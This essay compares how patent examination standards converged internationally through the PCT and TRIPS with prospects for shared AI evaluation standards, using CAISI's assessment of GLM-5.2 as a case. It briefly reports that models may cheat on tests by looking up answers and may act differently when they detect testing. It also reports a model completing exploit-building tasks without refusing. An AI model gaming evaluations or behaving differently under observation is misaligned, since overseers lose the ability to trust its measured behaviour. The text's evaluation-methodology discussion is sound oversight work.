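# Why Patent Examination Standards Converged Internationally, and Whether AI Evaluation Standards Could

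## What patent examiners decide and what AI evaluators measure

A patent is a right, granted by a state, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. It ordinarily lasts 20 years from filing, and its owner can enforce it in court. In return, the inventor has to publish how the invention works. Patent offices, the government bodies that grant patents, usually examine the invention first. Since the Paris Convention of 1883, the oldest of the treaties that link national patent systems, offices in different countries have come to ask nearly the same questions about an invention, use the same forms and read each other's findings, but almost none of them has to follow another's decision.

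Testing advanced AI models is a much newer practice than examining patents. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Several governments now run AI institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced AI, including frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). These institutes share an old problem with patent offices, because the same model or invention appears in many countries at once and every government wants to know much the same things about it. Whether evaluators could converge on shared standards, as patent offices did, depends partly on how similar the two jobs are.

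### A bicycle brake from filing to grant

Suppose an engineer has designed a new drum brake for bicycles. Inside the wheel hub, two curved pads press outwards against the wall of a metal drum. On an ordinary brake, the rider has to pull the lever further as the pads wear thin. In the new design, a spring pushes a small wedge in behind the pads as they wear, so the lever travel stays the same. On a long descent, though, the drum heats up and widens, so the wedge would slide in to fill the gap and the brake would drag once the drum cooled. To prevent this, the engineer has added a metal strip that bends when hot and locks the wedge in place.

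To get a patent, she files an application, which describes the invention in writing and ends in claims. The claims are the sentences that define what she wants to own. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that administers the main patent treaties, describes the procedure in its guide *How to Protect Inventions through Patents*. The description has to be clear and complete enough for a skilled person in the field to build the brake from it. The claims carry most of the commercial value. A broad claim covers more competing products, but it is also more likely to cover something that already exists. Our engineer starts with a broad claim, which covers any bicycle drum brake with a lever, two pads and a spring-driven wedge that takes up wear. The heat strip appears only in claim 2.

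The office first checks the paperwork and the fee. Then it searches the prior art, which is everything made public before the application's relevant date. If the applicant had shown her brake at a trade fair before filing, that display would count too, though some countries allow a grace period of six or twelve months. Suppose the search finds two documents. One describes an older bicycle drum brake that the rider adjusts by turning a screw. The other is a workshop manual for a car whose drum brakes have a spring-driven wedge.

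The examiner finds that the brake has industrial application, meaning some practical use, because it can be made and used on a bicycle. The brake is also novel. The older bicycle brake has no wedge and the car brake is not on a bicycle, so neither document alone shows everything in claim 1.

But novelty is a low bar. The European Patent Office (EPO), which grants patents for a group of European states, trains examiners with the example of a razor with four blades. If razors with one, two and three blades already exist, the fourth blade is new and still does not deserve a patent. Hence the requirement of inventive step, which US law calls non-obviousness: the invention must not be obvious to a skilled person, an imaginary practitioner with average ability and access to all the prior art. According to the EPO's *Inventive step* (2024), examiners work through five questions, and for claim 1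 they come out like this:

1. What is the closest prior art? The older bicycle brake. The car brake shares the wedge, but the starting point has to serve the same purpose as the invention.
2. What is the difference? The spring-driven wedge.
3. What technical effect does the difference have? The lever travel stays the same although nobody turns a screw.
4. What problem does that correspond to? How to make the older bicycle brake compensate for wear by itself.
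5. Would a skilled person, starting from that brake and trying to solve that problem, obviously arrive at the claim? Yes. A brake designer would look at other vehicles, and the car manual offers the wedge for exactly this job.

The questions exist to keep hindsight out, because almost any invention looks easy once someone has explained it. The examiner still has to use judgement. The EPO describes the questions as a procedure that guides the examiner, who makes the final decision, and another examiner might doubt that a bicycle designer reads car manuals.

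The examiner sends the engineer a written objection, and she narrows her claim to a brake with both the wedge and the heat strip. The examiner then goes through the same questions again. The strip stops the brake from dragging after a long descent, and neither of the two documents nor common knowledge in the field contains anything like it. The EPO usually takes that as enough for an inventive step, so the office grants the patent. This patent does not stop a competitor from selling a brake with the wedge alone.

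At the EPO, a division of three technically qualified examiners makes the decision, according to the EPO's *European Patent Guide*. If the engineer had not met the objection, the division would have refused the application under Article 97(2) of the European Patent Convention, as the EPO's *Examination procedure* explains. Even after a patent is granted, anyone may file an opposition within nine months of the grant's publication, according to the EPO's *General Part*.

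### Why one invention needs many examinations

Each country grants its own patents, and the engineer can enforce hers only within the jurisdiction of the country that granted it, according to WIPO's overview *Patent law*. Anyone may copy the brake where she has no patent, so if she wants to sell it in Europe, the United States and Japan, she needs a patent in each. She therefore files twin applications, which are applications for the same invention at two or more offices. The Paris Convention gives her 12 months after the first filing to file the others without losing her original date.

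Each office then examines the brake for itself. The Convention makes the resulting patents independent of one another. WIPO's *Summary of the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property (1883)* explains that a grant in one member state does not oblige any other to grant, and that no state may refuse a patent on the ground that another state has refused it. The rule covers only the outcome of another office's examination, so a Japanese examiner may not reject the brake because the Americans did, but may reject it because of the same car manual that the Americans found. Much of the later history of patent cooperation involves offices sharing such evidence while still deciding separately.

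There are regional exceptions, such as the EPO, whose grant covers several European states after a single examination because those states agreed by treaty to share an office. But as the Congressional Research Service's *Multinational Patent Acquisition and Enforcement* put it in 2001, "No true global patent system exists". Inventors still pay fees, translation costs and local attorneys, and they may receive decisions that don't match. Several offices also search the same literature for the same invention. Inventors and offices therefore both had a reason to want convergence long before anyone agreed on how to get there.

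### A model from objective to report

In the summer of 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Three weeks later the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 was some months behind the frontier, but CAISI ran the same tests on the leading US models of the time, so the report also shows how evaluators treat frontier models.

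An evaluation starts with a purpose. CAISI wanted to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and to compare it with earlier American and Chinese models. Evaluators then have to say exactly what they are measuring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, advises evaluators to write down a precise definition before running anything and to state what it leaves out. "Good at science" is too vague, for example, so they might instead measure the ability to answer graduate-level science questions.

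Next comes the choice of tasks. Evaluators mostly use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and CAISI reported nine for capabilities. Four of them, with scores in per cent, show how differently they behave:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
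| PortBench | Rewrite a software tool in another programming language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer expert-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve advanced high-school mathematics problems | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.7 ± 1.0 |

On the last two rows, every model scores above 90 and the differences are mostly within the margins of error. The Network calls such a benchmark saturated. An evaluator who had chosen only those two benchmarks would have concluded that GLM-5.2 had nearly caught up, but on ExploitBench it scored little more than a third of what Mythos Preview did.

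Whoever picks the tasks therefore has considerable influence over the result. Z.ai placed its model between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had written itself and that the model could not have seen in training. Similarly, another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, looked roughly level with US frontier models on benchmarks its developer had selected but trailed them on others from a suite that CAISI had committed to in advance.

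The evaluator then has to bring out the model's full ability through prompting, tools and tuning, which is called elicitation. A low score may mean a weak model or poor elicitation, and you can't tell which from the score alone. On the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. For the capability tests, CAISI also used versions of the US models without their outer layer of safety filters, so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up properly.

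Elicitation can also go too far when an evaluator keeps adjusting prompts on the same questions, because the prompts end up fitting those questions but few others. The Network's remedy is to split the tasks into a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% held back for the reported score.

Evaluators use mechanical scoring where the task allows it. On PortBench, a hidden set of software checks either passes or fails. On ExploitBench, a model earns up to 16 flags for each flaw, depending on how powerful an attack it builds. For free-form answers, evaluators often use a second AI model as the grader, and the Network asks them to check a sample of its marks against human judgement.

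CAISI reported its findings on GLM-5.2 without approving or refusing the model, which had been free to download for three weeks by the time the report was published. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. The model turned down most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks.

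Three kinds of evaluator do this work. Developers test their own models, as Z.ai did. Private evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR, test from outside. AI institutes also run tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute began building one of the first large teams in November 2023. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's review of its first year, describes tests at three levels of effort, from automated runs that take a few days to studies with human experts that take several weeks. In the United States, CAISI has agreements with developers to test models before their public release, according to NIST, its parent agency. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters used the new name in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which described the agency's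 part in testing frontier models before deployment. The agency's published evaluations carry the old name.

### A measurement and a decision

The engineer came away with a legal right, and Z.ai came away with a report about its model. It is tempting to conclude that AI evaluators have the easier road to convergence, and the argument would go like this:

1. A patent examination ends in a decision, which changes what people may lawfully do.
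2. An AI evaluation ends in a measurement, which by itself changes nobody's rights.
3. A decision binds only where the deciding state has power, while a measurement holds wherever someone repeats the test in the same way.
4. So evaluators can share results across borders more easily than patent offices can share decisions.

Premise 1 is sound for offices that examine the substance of applications, which not every office does. But examiners search the prior art before they decide, and the search report contains factual findings about which documents exist, when they are dated and what they show. An examiner in another country can check those findings. An AI evaluation is more like the search report on the brake than the patent on it.

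Premise 2 describes current practice fairly well. The UK institute wrote in its early account that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to act as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. In the United States, testing of frontier models is voluntary. The White House finalised a framework in August 2026 for testing the models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but a month later it had still not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, contrasts this with cars, for which one federal agency both runs crash tests and sets national safety standards.

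For now, developers mostly decide whether to release their models, but governments could attach consequences to evaluation scores. The UK institute has worked on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger protective action once a model reaches them.

Premise 3 is the weak one, because it is hard for evaluators to run a test "in the same way". CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, which CAISI attributes to differences in prompts, supporting software and the amount of text a model may produce. It also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that tests through Z.ai's commercial service might give different results. Other evaluators can therefore rely on a score only if they know how the test was set up. A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. Evaluators can share results without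 giving up any legal power, which patent offices cannot do with decisions, but evaluators need to explain more about how they got their results.

### Four degrees of convergence

"Convergence" can mean several things, and a country may converge a lot in one sense and not at all in another. This section distinguishes four degrees of convergence, which differ in how much work an authority still has to do itself on an invention or model that someone else has already handled.

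Common form means that countries accept the same format and procedure. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, the brake engineer can file one international application, in one language and for one application fee, instead of separate papers for each country. Each office where she then seeks a patent still decides for itself whether to grant one. Patents have nearly achieved common form, with more than 150 countries in the treaty system. The AI counterpart is shared testing software. The UK institute built Inspect, an open-source program for writing and running evaluations, and CAISI used it in testing GLM-5.2, including on a version of a science benchmark that the British institute hosts.

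Countries have common criteria when they apply the same legal or technical tests, even if their paperwork differs. Two patent offices share a criterion if both ask whether the brake would have been obvious to a skilled person, even if one calls the test "inventive step" and the other "non-obviousness", and they may still reach different answers. Two AI institutes share a criterion if both report only scores from tasks that they kept out of tuning, as the Network recommends. Patent offices agree on the main questions, and a trade agreement called TRIPS sets a legal minimum for its members, but national laws still differ on matters such as grace periods and the treatment of computer programs.

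Use of findings means that one authority reads and reuses another's evidence but decides for itself. A US examiner with the engineer's twin application can save hours of searching by finding the car manual in the European search report, but still decides whether the manual makes the brake obvious. Patent offices have organised this into a routine practice they call work-sharing. In AI, the UK institute would be using findings if it read CAISI's records of how GLM-5.2 failed its tests and wrote its own assessment. When CAISI compares its scores with Z.ai's, it is doing something closer to an examiner reading the applicant's own description, because Z.ai made the model and is not an authority.

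Acceptance of results means that one authority treats another's result as binding. When it runs both ways, it is usually called mutual recognition. The nearest thing in patents is the European grant, which can protect the brake in Portugal without any Portuguese examiner having looked at it, though Portugal helps to run the office that makes the grant. Separate national offices almost never accept each other's results, so a Japanese grant does not bind a Canadian examiner. The AI equivalent would be a government that bars untested models from its market but admits one solely because another country's institute passed it. This would require a pass-or-fail result and a rule that makes market access depend on it, neither of which a voluntary system supplies.

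## One application and one search: the Patent Cooperation Treaty

The brake engineer has 12 months to file abroad under the right of priority in the Paris Convention. Suppose a rival shows an identical brake at a trade fair five months after her first filing. If the engineer files in Japan in month 12 and claims priority, the Japanese examiner must judge the brake by the date of the first filing, so the rival's display is not prior art. The right covers only what the first application describes. If she had thought of the heat strip in month 8 and added it only to the Japanese application, her claim to the strip would carry the Japanese filing date.

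But by the end of that year she would need a separate application for every country, on the local form and usually in the local language. She would have to pay for them all, often before any office had told her whether the brake was new. The Patent Cooperation Treaty, which governments signed in Washington in 1970, lets her put most of this off for another year and a half. It supplements the Paris Convention. Under Article 1, as set out in WIPO's *Notes on the Patent Cooperation Treaty* (1970), no provision of the new treaty may reduce anyone's rights under the older one.

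### Why offices wanted it in the 1960s

Arpad Bogsch, who drafted most of the treaty and later ran WIPO, tells its story in WIPO's *The First Twenty-Five Years of the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) 1970-1995* (1995). By the mid-1960s, some patent offices were so backlogged that an inventor might have lost commercial interest in an invention before the office decided on it. The United States kept applications secret in the meantime, so competitors could not see what might soon be patented. Much of the workload came from several offices examining the same inventions, without access to each other's work.

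BIRPI, the Geneva secretariat that became WIPO, also worried about countries that registered patents without examining them. *The BIRPI Plan for a Patent Co-operation Treaty*, an article that survives as a UNIDO document, described how worthless patents in those countries worked as monopolies until someone paid for a long lawsuit. Most developing countries registered patents this way, and they had the fewest trained people and the smallest libraries with which to start examining them.

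One patent valid everywhere would have dealt with both problems. Bogsch thought this impossible in the 1960s and still did in 1995. Governments want patents in their own language, and with few exceptions they do not trust another office to judge which inventions deserve one. So on 8 June 1966 Bogsch and Edward Brenner, the US commissioner of patents, chalked a more modest scheme on a blackboard in Brenner's office. In September the executive committee of the Paris Convention's members asked BIRPI to study ways to cut the duplication.

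The draft that BIRPI showed to experts from 25 countries in October 1967 was bolder than the final treaty. It included an optional certificate of patentability, which one office would issue after a full examination and other states could choose to recognise, but an office that had doubts could still examine the invention again from scratch. The planners of the European patent system wanted a single authority to do all the searching. In the final treaty, the examination produces only a preliminary opinion, several offices share the searching, and Article 16 mentions a single authority only as a hope. The Washington conference adopted this version unanimously in June 1970, and 20 countries signed it immediately. Governments took eight more years to change their laws and prepare their offices, and the first applicants filed on 1 June 1978.

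### Thirty months with the brake

The engineer files her first application at her national office in month 0. In month 12 she files one international application, in one language, and claims priority from the first. It consists of a request that identifies her, the description, the claims, any drawings and a short abstract. From the day she files it, it has the effect of a national application in every member state. The office that receives it checks its form, keeps a copy, and sends copies to WIPO and to a searching authority, a national or regional patent office that also searches international applications.

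At about month 16 she receives the search report, a list of the documents that bear on her claims. Since 2004 a written opinion has come with it, in which the authority says whether each claim appears to be new, inventive and industrially applicable. Mossinghoff (2003), a former head of the US patent office, described this change in *Patent Harmonization Through the UN* shortly before it took effect. If the report is bad, she can drop the application and save the cost of going further. If it is mixed, she can amend her claims.

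WIPO publishes the application and the search report soon after month 18. Competitors can then read what she wants to patent and which documents count against it.

Until about month 22 the applicant may ask for a preliminary examination, in which she can amend the application and argue with an examiner before receiving a second opinion. Mossinghoff reported that almost 80% of applicants asked for one. In 1995 the request also extended the deadline for going to national offices from month 20 to month 30. Since 2002 the general limit has been 30 months with or without a request, and few applicants now make one.

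By month 30 she has to choose where to continue. To go on in the United States and Japan, she pays each office's fees, hires local attorneys and supplies a Japanese translation. The EPO gives her until month 31. Each office then runs its own examination, though some will examine her application sooner if the written opinion was favourable.

### Reading a search report

Claim 1 of the application covers the brake with its wedge, and claim 2 adds the heat strip. Suppose the searching authority finds the older bicycle brake and the car manual that the first examiner found, and also two documents that the examiner missed. Its report might look like this:

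| Category | Document | Relevant to claim |
|---|---|---|
| X | Japanese patent application: a bicycle drum brake with a spring-driven wedge | 1 |
| Y | Older patent: a bicycle drum brake that the rider adjusts with a screw | 1 |
| Y | Workshop manual: a car drum brake with a spring-driven wedge | 1 |
| A | Journal article: how brake drums widen on long descents | 2 |

An X marks a document that is enough by itself to defeat the claim, either by showing everything in the claim or by making the claim obvious. A Y marks a document that defeats the claim only when combined with another, where the combination would be obvious to a skilled person. The two Y documents here reflect the same reasoning about inventive step that led the first examiner to object. An A marks background. The article describes the problem that the heat strip solves but offers no solution, so it does not count against the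 claim.

In the written opinion, the examiner would conclude that claim 1 is not new and that claim 2 appears to be both new and inventive. By paying for one search, the engineer learns that only the heat strip is worth trying to patent in Japan, more than a year before she has to pay to pursue a patent there. According to WIPO's history, an average search report cites around five documents.

### What searching offices owe and what states keep

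To be appointed as a searching authority by the treaty's members, an office must have at least 100 examiners and search a minimum collection of patent documents and scientific literature. The rules define this collection by country and period so that every authority looks in the same places. They now also require a quality management system with internal review, on which authorities report regularly. In 1995 nine offices did the searches for some 80 states; today there are more than twenty authorities. BIRPI had said in 1967 that its hardest problem would be to keep searches uniformly good across offices, and Bogsch was careful to describe the staff and documentation rules only as steps towards comparable results.

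The treaty sets strict rules for the form of applications but leaves the substance of patent law almost entirely to states. No office may reject an international application on formal grounds if it meets the treaty's requirements. Under Article 27(5), in WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT)*, each state may prescribe "such substantive conditions of patentability as it desires". Article 33 defines novelty and inventive step, but only for the nonbinding preliminary opinion, and a state may apply other criteria when it decides on the patent. Every national examiner therefore receives an opinion based on the same definition, but doesn't have to adopt that definition.

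### Did states join because they gave up so little?

Bogsch called the compromise between one world procedure and dozens of national ones indispensable, and credited it for the treaty's success. He was judging his own draft, but the failure of related negotiations supports him. A conference in the 1980s tried to revise the Paris Convention itself and produced nothing after five sessions, each weeks long. Talks at WIPO on harmonising the substance of patent law stalled in 2003. However, the comparison is imperfect because those negotiations also differed in another way. Mossinghoff, the US ambassador to the 1980s conference, blames countries that wanted to weaken patent protection, so delegations were fighting over who would gain as well as over how much freedom to give up.

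States could join because the treaty asked little of them, but applicants kept filing because of the savings. According to WIPO's history, national offices feared the extra work and patent agents feared for their fees. Japan was one of the five core governments in the drafting but was not among the first 18 members. Nine of those 18 were African states, which could now receive search reports without hiring examiners. Inventors saved a great deal. Bogsch estimated that the 40,000 international applications he expected in 1995 would replace a million national ones, assuming each covered 25 countries. In 2024 applicants filed about 274,000, more than in the system's first 17 years combined. About a quarter of them came from China and a fifth from the United States, which had supplied 43% in 1994.

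Joining still changed national law, and the United States is the best-documented case. The Senate consented to the treaty in October 1973, but the executive branch held back ratification until Congress had passed a law implementing it, the chair explained at a 1975 congressional hearing. The resulting bill went further than the treaty required. It gave people who filed only in the United States the same flexibility as those who used the treaty, according to *H.Rep. No. 94-592* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1975). In the White House memo *Enrolled Bill S. 24*, Cannon (1975) recommended that President Ford sign the bill.

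Mossinghoff claims more broadly that joining the treaty requires minimum patent standards and that many countries raised theirs to do so. He names none of these countries, and Article 27(5) lets each state set its own substantive conditions for patentability. Changes in procedure are well documented, but changes in what countries count as patentable are plausible mainly where a country had little patent law to begin with.

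### What the AI institutes have agreed

AI institutes do not yet have a common form, but they have begun by writing down common practice. In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus and five open questions, which appear in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Three of the points concern reports. Evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work. They should describe each evaluation separately, along with the elicitation behind it, and they should put the headline findings in terms a non-specialist can follow. The other five concern the tests. Evaluators should:

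- settle their objective before they start;
- match the set-up to what they want to know, which may be the model's best performance or its ordinary performance;
- check the quality of their results even on a small budget, for example by reading transcripts;
- strengthen validity, with uncertainty estimates and realistic test conditions;
- consider other languages and cultures, where safeguards may work differently.

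All of this is sensible, and general enough that two institutes could follow every point and still publish scores that nobody could compare.

The open questions are closer to those a common form would have to settle. They include whether evaluators should start from a risk model (a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm), what they should do first when money and time are short, how much they should publish, and how they should test a whole AI system, with its tools and settings, as well as the model inside it. Members also thought report templates would be useful but could not agree on how flexible they should be.

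Members have since published papers on three of these, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore's institute described how to build test environments that resemble a system's real use. Canada's argued for maximum transparency, except for sensitive material such as chemical or biological datasets and methods for defeating safeguards. France's advised evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. None of the papers is about the flexibility of templates.

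### The first shared document and the drafts around it

In July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul, the Network presented its first best-practice document. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary American draft that NIST had published six months earlier and announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. One of the comments on it, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), presented Princeton researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform.

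The Network addressed only the first two groups, since its document puts the interpretation of results out of scope. It asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and all settings. It also warns that models may cheat, for instance by searching for the answers online, and that they may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests they are being tested.

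The limits are narrow, though. The document covers automated evaluations of models, mostly with existing benchmarks. It leaves out:

- agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps;
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards;
- assessments that need expert judges;
- tests of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do;
- uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance compared with, say, an internet search;
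- the construction of new tests.

Much of what made CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 informative falls outside this scope. Its check of whether the model would refuse to help with hacking is a safeguard test, and PortBench looks much more like an agentic evaluation than a set of exam questions. Network members plan to work on agentic capabilities next.

NIST has started to fill some of the gaps on its own. In August 2026 it published a draft method for organisations to build their own assessments, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with one-size-fits-all tests. In November NIST released a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence". It is accepting comments on that draft until 22 February 2027.

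The slower route goes through ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, works through national standards bodies, including China's. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and a company can be certified without anyone testing a model. A 2022 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, covers how to measure the performance of classification models, which sort items into categories. The committee has since worked on the 42119 series on testing AI systems. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years, during which developers release several generations of frontier models.

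### Could a common test protocol and report spread in the same way?

An optimist could reason from the treaty to AI evaluation as follows:

1. Developers would save work if many governments took the same test report, as inventors did when many offices took the same application.
2. Governments could take the report without giving up any decision.
3. Evaluators agree on what the report should contain and how to run the tests behind it.
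4. Evaluators in different countries would do the work to a comparable standard.
5. So a common protocol and report could spread as the common application did.

Inventors had to file in every country where they wanted protection, so one form could replace 25. AI developers seldom face such duplicate requirements. Testing in the United States is voluntary, and a company can usually release a model in many countries without submitting a test report to any of them. The main exception is the European Union, whose code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for valid and reproducible evaluations. But demands from one government don't create duplicate work. Premise 1 would become true if several governments required tests and each wanted its own. Until then, outside evaluators have the most to gain, because their results are taken more seriously if others can compare them, and the Network wrote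 its document for them.

Premise 2 holds easily among the Network's members because their document is guidance and leaves out interpretation, which is where governments would most want to keep their freedom. Without interpretation, though, a government that reads only that a model scored 40.7% on ExploitBench has to work out for itself whether to worry, whereas the brake engineer can act on her written opinion.

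The premise is weaker outside the Network's membership. The Soviet Union attended the first drafting meeting for the patent treaty in 1967, and BIRPI kept the word "patent" out of the meeting's title because Soviet law mainly protected inventions with inventors' certificates. China does not belong to the Network, and CAISI takes part partly to "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Chinese institutes could still copy the methods, but the US position makes it awkward for them to adopt the format officially.

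Premise 3 is about half right, because evaluators are much closer to agreeing on what to report than on how to test. A patent application has the same parts whether it describes a brake or a drug, but tests of different abilities have less in common. Even for a single benchmark, the Network wants evaluators to score every model by the same criteria but does not ask for identical prompts, because finding a model's best performance may take a prompt that suits that model. CAISI, for example, used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests.

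Evaluators could already record their tests on a standard form. For GLM-5.2, the form would show that CAISI ran the model on its own servers, which prompt it used on which benchmark, how much text the model could produce and how many times CAISI repeated each task. Evaluators' scores would still differ because of such differences in method, but readers could see where the gaps came from. The treaty's founders made a similar choice when they standardised the application and the search report but left each office to decide whether to grant a patent.

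Little currently supports premise 4. No body appoints AI evaluators, and nobody has set a minimum staff or a minimum set of tests for them. The patent system's minimum documentation is hard to copy. Searching authorities can all use the same collection because prior art is public and stays just as useful after people read it. A shared benchmark loses its value once developers train on it, which is why the Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. Institutes would have to share tests with each other while hiding them from the companies they test.

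The patent system also had an institution to maintain its rules. WIPO's staff prepared amendments, and the assembly of member states met 22 times in the first 17 years to decide on them, so the procedure improved without a new treaty. The Network has a coordinator, currently the UK, but no assembly that can bind members, even on matters of form. Its American member is in some turmoil. Reuters relayed a report in October 2026 that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government has also declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, which makes it hard for other countries to adopt the same protocol.

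On this evidence, institutes could adopt a common report form now, since they need no law for it and already record most of what it would contain. A common protocol is further off, because governments would first have to require tests. In the patent case, governments had been requiring inventors to file applications for well over a century by the time Bogsch and Brenner drew their diagram.

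## Minimum legal criteria tied to trade: the TRIPS Agreement

The Patent Cooperation Treaty left every state free to decide what deserves a patent. Most states have since given up part of that freedom in a trade agreement. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) took effect in 1995 as part of the founding package of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article 27 requires WTO members to make patents available for inventions that are new, involve an inventive step and are capable of industrial application. If a member does not comply, another member can bring a case against it and may win permission to retaliate against its exports.

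This made a great difference to drug companies but little to the brake engineer, since countries that granted patents at all generally granted them on brakes.

### Where the three-part test came from

In the 1950s, European patent laws differed much more than they do now. According to *The European Patent* (2013), a history of Europe's postwar patent projects, they had different conditions for a grant, exclusions, standards of novelty and lengths of protection. In judging novelty, British law counted only what people had known or used in Britain, so a car manual on sale only in Italy could not have defeated the engineer's claim there.

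European governments agreed on the basic criteria in the Council of Europe's *Convention on the Unification of Certain Points of Substantive Law on Patents* (1963), better known as the Strasbourg Convention. Article 1 obliges the parties to grant patents for inventions that are industrially applicable, new and inventive, and to treat any other patent as invalid. The next articles define these terms much as the brake's examiner applied them. Anything available to the public before the filing or priority date counts as prior art, wherever it appeared, so the Italian manual would also count in Britain.

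As a treaty, Strasbourg started badly. Austria boycotted it because it opened so many kinds of invention to patents. It also needed eight ratifications, and the Council of Europe's convention entered into force only on 1 August 1980. Its wording spread much faster than its membership:

| Year | Text | What it did with the test | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Strasbourg Convention | Stated the test and defined its parts | Member states, from 1980 |
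| 1970 | Patent Cooperation Treaty | Used the same test for a preliminary opinion | No state's final decision |
| 1973 | European Patent Convention | Repeated Strasbourg's wording | The EPO, for European patents |
| 1994 | TRIPS | Extended the test to all fields of technology | Every WTO member |

The United States used "non-obvious" and "useful" to mean nearly the same things as "inventive step" and "capable of industrial application." By the 1980s, the main industrial countries had long been examining inventions against much the same test, and trade sanctions had not been needed to bring this about.

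They disagreed with many other countries about which inventions the test should apply to. Even Strasbourg let its members refuse patents on food and medicines for their first ten years. *Patents*, a chapter in a guide to TRIPS from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), reports that about 50 countries gave drug products no protection when the trade talks began in 1986. India also excluded alloys and methods of farming. Argentina would patent a process for making a drug unless it was the only way to make it, because a patent on the only process would have amounted to a patent on the drug. The Paris Convention permitted all of this because it set no criteria for patentability.

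The three criteria were therefore the least controversial part of Article 27. The phrase "in all fields of technology" was harder to agree on because it meant that a country could no longer allow patents on brakes but exclude medicines. The European Patent Convention has since adopted the phrase, as the extract in Open Casebook's *Patent* shows.

### How the test became compulsory

In 1986 the heads of twelve American firms that had lost sales to copies abroad, among them Pfizer, IBM and Monsanto, formed the Intellectual Property Committee. *Private Power, Public Law* (Sell, 2003) describes how the committee worked with Japanese and European business federations to draft an agreement based on the existing laws of industrial countries. In 1988 they presented it to the secretariat of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. For much of the twentieth century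 US courts had treated patents as monopolies, which were hard to reconcile with free trade. The committee persuaded American officials to see weak patent protection abroad as a barrier to American exports.

Meanwhile, the United States pressured individual countries. Section 301 of its trade law allows it to retaliate against countries whose practices it considers unfair. Drahos (2001), in *Negotiating Intellectual Property Rights*, considers its use against India and Brazil particularly important, because those two led the resistance and India had the expertise to answer the industrial countries' analysis. Sometimes an industry association applied much of the pressure. Chile granted no patents on medicines until 1991. When its government proposed a new law in 1990, the American drug makers' association, which wanted 25 years of protection, rejected the proposal as inadequate. Chile then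 offered 15 years, and the association said it was satisfied.

The trade negotiators' draft of July 1990 left open whether patents had to cover all fields of technology, and it would have let countries exclude products from patenting on grounds of public health or nutrition. By December, opposition to covering all fields had collapsed. The final text omits the broad health exclusion but allows narrower ones, such as for methods of medical treatment and for plants and animals other than micro-organisms. It sets a minimum patent term of 20 years from filing. A footnote lets members read "inventive step" as "non-obvious", which allowed the United States to keep its own term.

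A country that wanted to join the WTO had to accept TRIPS along with the tariff cuts. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old GATT, so a country that refused the package would also have lost its treaty rights in their markets. Developing countries got five years to comply. Those that had not previously granted drug patents got up to ten years to introduce them, but in the meantime they had to accept drug patent applications and keep them for later examination. The least developed countries got longer, and WTO members have since extended their exemption for medicines to 2033.

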